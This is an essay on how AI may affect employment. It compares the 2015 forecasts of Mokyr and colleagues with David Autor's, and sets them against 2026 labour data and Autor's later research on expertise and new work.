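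In *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Goldman's Joseph Briggs believes companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns. Mokyr and colleagues cited similar work by Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, who linked the loss of middle-skill jobs to recessions and the jobless recoveries after them. If Briggs is right, low unemployment in late 2026 is only weak evidence that AI will spare jobs, because any layoffs would tend to come in the next recession.

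### Young workers

The best-known evidence that people are already losing work to AI concerns the young. Faisal reports an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. The study estimates an effect, so it is more informative than a company's press release. Its finding also fits Vipond's account of bootmakers, whose old trade shrank because young men stopped entering it.

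Any estimate of AI's effect depends on what would have happened without it, however. Goldman describes the whole job market as "low-hire, low-fire" (Lichtenberg 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). When employers neither hire nor fire, people who already have jobs keep them and people looking for their first one are stuck, whatever the reason for the caution. If this alone explained young people's difficulty, they would be struggling just as much in occupations that AI barely affects. A convincing estimate has to show that they are not, and that older workers in the exposed occupations have fared better than the young ones. The software industry also hired heavily during the pandemic, so a benchmark taken from those years would make an ordinary correction look like displacement.

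Many of these young people will have gone into other occupations, so a 19 percent shortfall does not mean that 19 percent of them are idle. Unemployment among all 20- to 24-year-olds rose from 7.1 percent in June to 7.5 percent in October 2026, a small change for such a volatile figure. Wilkins adds that unemployment among early-career tech workers has risen above the average for their industry. In most industries that would be normal, because people in their early twenties are about twice as likely to be unemployed as people over 25, so it is notable only if young tech workers used to be an exception.

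AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some exposed occupations, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 2015 paper ruled out widespread, long-term idleness, and the national figures show no sign that AI has caused it.

### Are the safer jobs still safe?

Language models, the AI systems that read and write text, do a lot of work that no programmer could have reduced to explicit rules, such as drafting a contract or repairing a program they have not seen before. Mokyr and colleagues had described hard-to-automate jobs as combining new information with new physical settings and fine coordination. Handling new information no longer protects a job much by itself. This leaves a copywriter more exposed than an electrician rewiring an old house, who also has to work in a new physical setting and with fine coordination.

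Goldman sees weakness in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of tech, which fits this reading. These fields are mostly desk work, some of it far from routine. Wilkins writes that by late October a Goldman memo was also describing effects in finance, telecoms and administrative services. If displaced workers now crowd into other jobs, they may come from better-paid work than the paper's bookkeepers.

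So far the broader numbers have barely changed. In October 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found unemployment of 2.1 percent in management and professional occupations and 5.5 percent in service occupations such as cooking and cleaning. Professional and business services added 70,000 jobs that month. The much smaller information industry, which includes publishing and some software, lost 33,000 over three months. The unemployment gap between high school and college graduates had already shrunk from 3.8 points in 2013 to 2.8 in 2014, as the economy recovered and long before anyone used a language model at work, so the narrower gap now may not be a sign of AI hurting graduates' job prospects.

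Language models have arguably overturned part of the paper's account of what machines can't do, though employment has only begun to change as a result. Mokyr and colleagues did expect future machines to reason, and they cited research suggesting that demand for cognitive work had peaked around 2000, but their description of the safer jobs didn't take that expectation into account.

### Flexible and insecure work

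Mokyr and colleagues also expected work to resemble pre-factory work in some ways, with looser hours and less separation between job and home, because technology makes it easy to match people with small pieces of work. Uber does this for car journeys, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk for tasks that take minutes. They thought the change would come mainly through firms that supply contract workers rather than through more self-employment.

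Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth considered flexible hours a mixed blessing. They help parents, and the economist Claudia Goldin had found that men's and women's pay was more equal in industries that allow them. But employers often control the schedule. Almost half of part-time workers got only a week's notice of their hours, and one clothing-store employee had to phone every morning to ask whether she was working that day.

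Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth were right about self-employment. About 8.7 million Americans outside farming worked for themselves in unincorporated businesses in both March 2015 and October 2026, although total employment grew from 148 million to 164 million. Over the same period, the number working part time because they couldn't get full-time hours fell from 6.7 million to 4.8 million. That looks like less insecurity, but the country was still recovering from a deep recession in 2015, and the number rose by 339,000 in October 2026 alone. Neither series separately counts people employed through contract firms or people with unpredictable shifts, so the forecast that mattered most to workers remains largely untested.

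### Cheap goods and public money

The British government did little for people displaced by the Industrial Revolution. Mokyr and colleagues wrote that public policy would have to soften the worst effects of the coming transition. They saw a "distinct possibility" that some workers would need redistribution to supplement their wages. They also thought governments might have to provide more of what the philosopher John Rawls called primary goods, in which they included food, housing, education and health care. They wrote that the change could be comparable in scale to the New Deal. They did not say how large the supplements should be or who should pay for them.

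Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth hoped that cheaper goods would make up for much of the effect of low wages. If machines make food, clothing and housing less expensive, a person on a low wage can live well, and inequality in access to necessities can shrink even while income inequality grows. This is persuasive for clothes and entertainment, since a billionaire's phone, for example, is not much better than a cleaner's.

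The paper describes housing both as something that will become relatively cheaper and as something the state may have to provide. Both could be true, since a cheaper house may still cost more than the poorest can pay, but the second looks like the safer forecast. Machines may make a house cheaper to build, but they can't add land near the center of a city, and if top incomes grow faster than the rest, the rich can more easily outbid everyone else for it. A cash supplement would not solve the problem where builders can't add homes, because much of the money would go into higher rents.

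Care is harder still to make affordable. If a cook earns $15 an hour and needs childcare in order to work, and a carer who looks after three children also earns $15 an hour, the cook pays at least $5 an hour, a third of their wage. That share would stay the same if both wages doubled or halved, and cheaper televisions wouldn't change it. The cook can afford childcare only if the carer earns less than the cook, takes on more children or is replaced by a machine, or if the state pays.

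This puts two of the paper's hopes in conflict. Looking after small children or frail old people means adjusting all day to new situations and handling bodies gently, which is the sort of work Mokyr and colleagues thought would stay with humans. As long as it does, it will provide jobs and remain expensive. If robots ever make it cheap, the displaced workers who took it up will need other jobs.

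## How did David Autor answer the same question in the same issue?

The Summer 2015 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* had three articles on automation. The first (pages 3 to 30) was by David Autor, an MIT economist who had edited the journal until the year before, and the second (pages 31 to 50) was by Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth. The third was by Gill Pratt, who had managed robotics programs for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?*, Pratt (2015) argued that robots might soon become much more varied and useful, because computing was improving exponentially and robots could learn from examples and from one another's experience. According to Discover's *What a Robot 'Cambrian Explosion' Means*, he thought this would greatly improve people's lives but also disrupt the economy.

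Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, asked why any work is left if people keep inventing ways to save labor. In farming, for example, the share of American workers fell from 41 percent in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000, mostly because of machinery and other technology. He answered that most jobs combine several tasks, and that automating some of them usually makes the others more valuable.

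Autor borrows a model from the economist Michael Kremer, who named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, one bad step ruins the whole product. Suppose a product sells for $100 and takes five steps, each of which succeeds 80 percent of the time. If the worker on the last step raises its success rate to 90 percent, the average product is worth only about $4 more, because there is only a 41 percent chance that the other four steps all succeed. If machines take over those four steps and get each one right 99 percent of the time, the same improvement is worth almost $10.

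Whether the worker sees any of that money depends on three things. First, the worker has to be able to do the tasks that remain. Someone who is expert with a shovel but can't drive an excavator will lose out. Second, it depends on how demand responds to the improvement. As farming became more productive, households spent a smaller share of their income on food, but as medicine improved, they spent a larger share on health. Third, pay rises little if other people can easily enter the occupation. When house prices went up, so many people became real estate brokers that the average broker earned no more than before.

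Autor's main example is the bank teller, which he takes from the work of the economist James Bessen. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010, yet the number of tellers rose slightly, from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers per branch fell by more than a third. That made branches cheaper to run, and the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent. With less cash to handle, tellers spent more time selling credit cards, loans and investments.

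Cash machines didn't eliminate bank tellers, but these figures don't show that they increased the number of tellers. If each branch has a third fewer tellers and there are 40 percent more branches, the total falls by about 7 percent, so the overall growth in teller jobs probably came from other years or places. Deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches, and tellers shrank as a share of all workers. Autor warns against treating the case as typical.

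### Routine tasks and the shrinking middle

Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had earlier defined routine tasks as those that people can reduce entirely to explicit rules, such as doing the calculations in simple bookkeeping, filing records or repeating one exact movement on an assembly line. Many of these tasks belonged to middle-skill jobs. Computers were much worse at what Autor calls abstract tasks, such as solving problems and persuading people, and at manual tasks, such as cleaning a room or helping a patient out of bed. Professionals and managers do most of the abstract work and low-paid service workers do most of the manual work, so computers mainly replaced workers in middle-skill jobs.

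This is the hollowing out that worried Mokyr and colleagues. In the United States, sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60 percent of employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012. From 1993 to 2010, the share of middle-wage jobs also fell in all 16 European countries for which Autor gives figures, by between 4.9 percentage points in Portugal and 14.9 in Ireland.

The same three conditions explain what happened to pay at the two ends. Computers gave doctors and lawyers better information, demand for their services kept growing, and newcomers needed years of training. Cleaners and cooks gained little from computers, and almost anyone could enter their occupations. Their numbers grew quickly after 2000 while their wages fell. Autor had a "strong hunch" that people who had lost middle-skill jobs, or never found one, were taking this work instead. Mokyr and colleagues also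 describe workers crowding into these jobs.

The two papers differ more on high-skill jobs, whose growth had slowed since 2000. The historians cited research suggesting that demand for cognitive work had peaked. Autor doubted that computers were replacing professionals, because companies would then have been investing heavily in computers. In early 2014, investment in information equipment and software was only 3.5 percent of GDP, a level last seen in 1995. He blamed the slowdown on the dot-com crash, the financial crisis and Chinese imports. But the price of computing had collapsed, as he explains elsewhere in the article, so companies could have replaced more people while spending less.

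Autor predicted that the hollowing out of middle-skill work would not continue indefinitely. Many middle-skill jobs combine technical tasks with flexibility and personal contact. His examples were radiology technicians, plumbers, electricians, and some clerical and marketing jobs. He conjectured that employers couldn't give the technical tasks to machines and leave workers only the easy ones without a substantial loss of quality. But he cautioned that American schools and training programs might not produce enough people able to do these jobs.

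### Polanyi's paradox

Autor's account of what computers can't do comes from the philosopher and chemist Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we know more than we can tell". People can crack an egg on the edge of a bowl, recognize a bird from a glimpse or write a persuasive paragraph, but they can't state the rules they follow, so programmers can't write those rules into code. Autor calls this Polanyi's paradox.

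Autor saw two ways around it. One is for engineers to simplify the surroundings enough for an inflexible machine to work in them. In Amazon's warehouses, robots carried shelves across a level floor to people, who picked out the goods. Google's self-driving car of the time followed detailed maps prepared by hand, and its driver had to take over at an unexpected detour.

The other way is machine learning, in which a program infers the rules from examples. If a programmer writes a rule that chairs must have backs, the program will miss some chairs, but without that rule it will count small tables as chairs. A learning program instead uses thousands of labeled pictures to estimate which features make an object likely to be a chair. In 2015 Autor found the results "typically only so-so". IBM's Watson, for instance, had beaten the champions of the quiz show Jeopardy but had also answered "Toronto"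 in the category of US cities. Autor did not think that machines would soon do the vast majority of tasks, though he knew that some researchers expected learning programs to match or exceed people.

Autor has since changed his mind about the paradox. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, write that AI has "arguably overcome" it, because AI can acquire tacit knowledge without anyone having to state it explicitly.

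### Which answer does machine learning damage more?

Like Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, Autor expected work to last and was more concerned about who would get the income. He wrote that if machines ever made human labor superfluous, society would have vast wealth and a serious fight over how to share it. His main remedy was education, while Mokyr and colleagues looked to wage supplements and public services. Autor based his argument on the tasks within jobs and several decades of employment data, while Mokyr and colleagues based theirs on failed forecasts and products nobody had yet imagined.

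Autor's argument depends more on machines lacking tacit skill. Automation can still raise the value of the tasks that remain, but tacit skill was his reason for thinking that valuable tasks would remain. Language models can now write a persuasive paragraph, one of his examples of tacit skill, though they can't crack an egg, which is another. In the O-ring example, the worker gains when machines take over four of the five steps but has no work left to sell when they take over the fifth. His forecast for middle-skill jobs has the same weakness, and it looks safer for plumbers than for marketing staff.

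Mokyr and colleagues had already assumed that machines would learn to reason, at least to some extent, so machine learning weakens their case less than it weakens Autor's. But they are also less specific about which jobs people will have.

### Counting the jobs nobody foresaw

Autor's later research measures the emergence of new kinds of work, which the historians could only illustrate. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) built a database of the job titles that emerged over eight decades and linked it to census records. They estimate that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940.

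The figure strongly supports the claim that people underestimate future work, but it has two limitations. Official lists can be slow to include a job. Autor and Thompson mention that US statistical agencies did not recognize sommeliers until 2010, though restaurants had certainly employed them before then. The change also took 78 years. At a steady pace, the share of workers in the old specialties would have fallen by a little over 1 percent a year, so the figure doesn't show that new work can appear quickly enough to offset a sudden wave of automation.

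New work has also become less useful to the people whom machines displace. From 1940 to 1980, it was spread across occupations in much the same way as existing work and included skilled factory and office jobs. After 1980, much of it was professional, technical or managerial, while the jobs lost to automation were mostly in factories and offices. The children of the weavers the historians describe could at least become telegraph operators, but a laid-off machine operator without a degree could rarely become a data scientist.

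A follow-up, *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* by Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), finds that new work pays a premium because few people yet have the expertise it requires. It also traces some new work to local surges in demand. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* gives the example of factories built during the Second World War, which seem to have helped local workers move into better-paid jobs that required more expertise. If that is right, governments can encourage new work.

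### Expertise and AI

Autor has also revised his account of who gains when a machine takes over part of a job. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the answer depends on whether the machine takes the harder tasks or the easier ones. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work around 1980. Software took over the accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic, which left them with the difficult problems. Their wages rose 39 percent and their employment fell 32 percent. Inventory clerks lost the tracking and pricing calculations that had required training, and kept the counting and stocking. Their wages fell 13 percent, but their employment grew 175 percent.

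In 2015 Autor treated ease of entry as a separate condition that could limit a worker's gains. In the newer theory, automation itself changes how many people can do the job. Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018, counting a task as expert if its description used specialized, uncommon words. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, its wages rose by 18 percent. Uncommon vocabulary is an imperfect sign of difficulty, since some difficult work has a plain description. The newer theory does explain why routine occupations often lost workers while their pay rose, which the older one did not.

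The theory implies that senior software engineers should gain as AI takes over their simpler work, while beginners lose basic programming, which had been their most expert task. Autor and Thompson expect pay for beginners to fall but think their numbers could grow as people with fewer technical skills enter the field. The Stanford estimate of reduced employment among young workers in exposed occupations suggests falling numbers so far, although new entrants need not be young. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that an occupation can also shrink because it has fewer tasks left.

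Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, ask how to get more of the good outcomes. They sort technologies into five types and consider only the type that creates new tasks to be clearly good for workers. Fiber optics, for example, gave electricians new things to learn and charge for, while a robot that installs cables makes an electrician's skill obsolete. They think companies invest too little in technologies that create new tasks, partly because AI developers are fixated on machines that outdo people at everything, and they propose changes to taxes, competition policy and public investment.

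They also argue that AI will more often assist experts than replace them, because a machine that works alone must be nearly flawless, while a tool such as a stethoscope can be useful without being infallible. This defense of human work differs from the one Autor made in 2015. It depends on machines making mistakes, so it weakens as they make fewer. Autor and Thompson point out that teams of people and computers could beat either alone at chess and Go only briefly, until the computers no longer needed human help.

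The economist Joshua Gans objected, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, that he still didn't know what "pro-worker AI" meant after reading the paper. One of the paper's own comparisons supports him. Acemoglu and colleagues approve of an app that guides cleaners with disabilities through their work, and disapprove of the one Amazon uses to direct and dismiss delivery drivers, but they guess that the technology is much the same and only the intention differs. A government would find it hard to base a tax rule on intention. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, adds that technology's effects on jobs are too unpredictable for officials to steer.

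### How sure is Autor now?

Autor ended his 2015 article by agreeing with the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1966 that the world's economic problems were problems of scarcity, not of "intolerable abundance". In 2026 he and Thompson used the same phrase for a future they take seriously, in which human labor is no longer scarce and most people have nothing to sell. They fear that democracy might not survive for long in such a world. They are optimistic that this future is not approaching rapidly, and "highly confident" that most adults in 2030 will work in jobs much like today's, but they are less certain about 2040 and 2050.

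They therefore want policies that would help in either case. One is universal basic capital, which would give everyone a share in productive assets from birth. It would suit the long run in Restrepo's model, where people still earn wages but nearly all income goes to the owners of machines. But if only recent and future generations received it, ownership would take decades to spread.

Another is wage insurance, a more specific version of the wage supplement that Mokyr and colleagues left vague. An American program for workers displaced by foreign trade paid half the difference between the old wage and a lower new one, for a limited period such as two years. Someone whose pay fell from $1,000 a week to $700 would have received $150 a week. Eligible workers found jobs about three months sooner and earned roughly $18,000 more over four years, not counting the payments, and the program covered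 its own cost through higher taxes and lower unemployment benefits. But wage insurance would not help a young person who never got a first job, and a worker whose skill had permanently lost its value would still earn the lower wage when the payments stopped.
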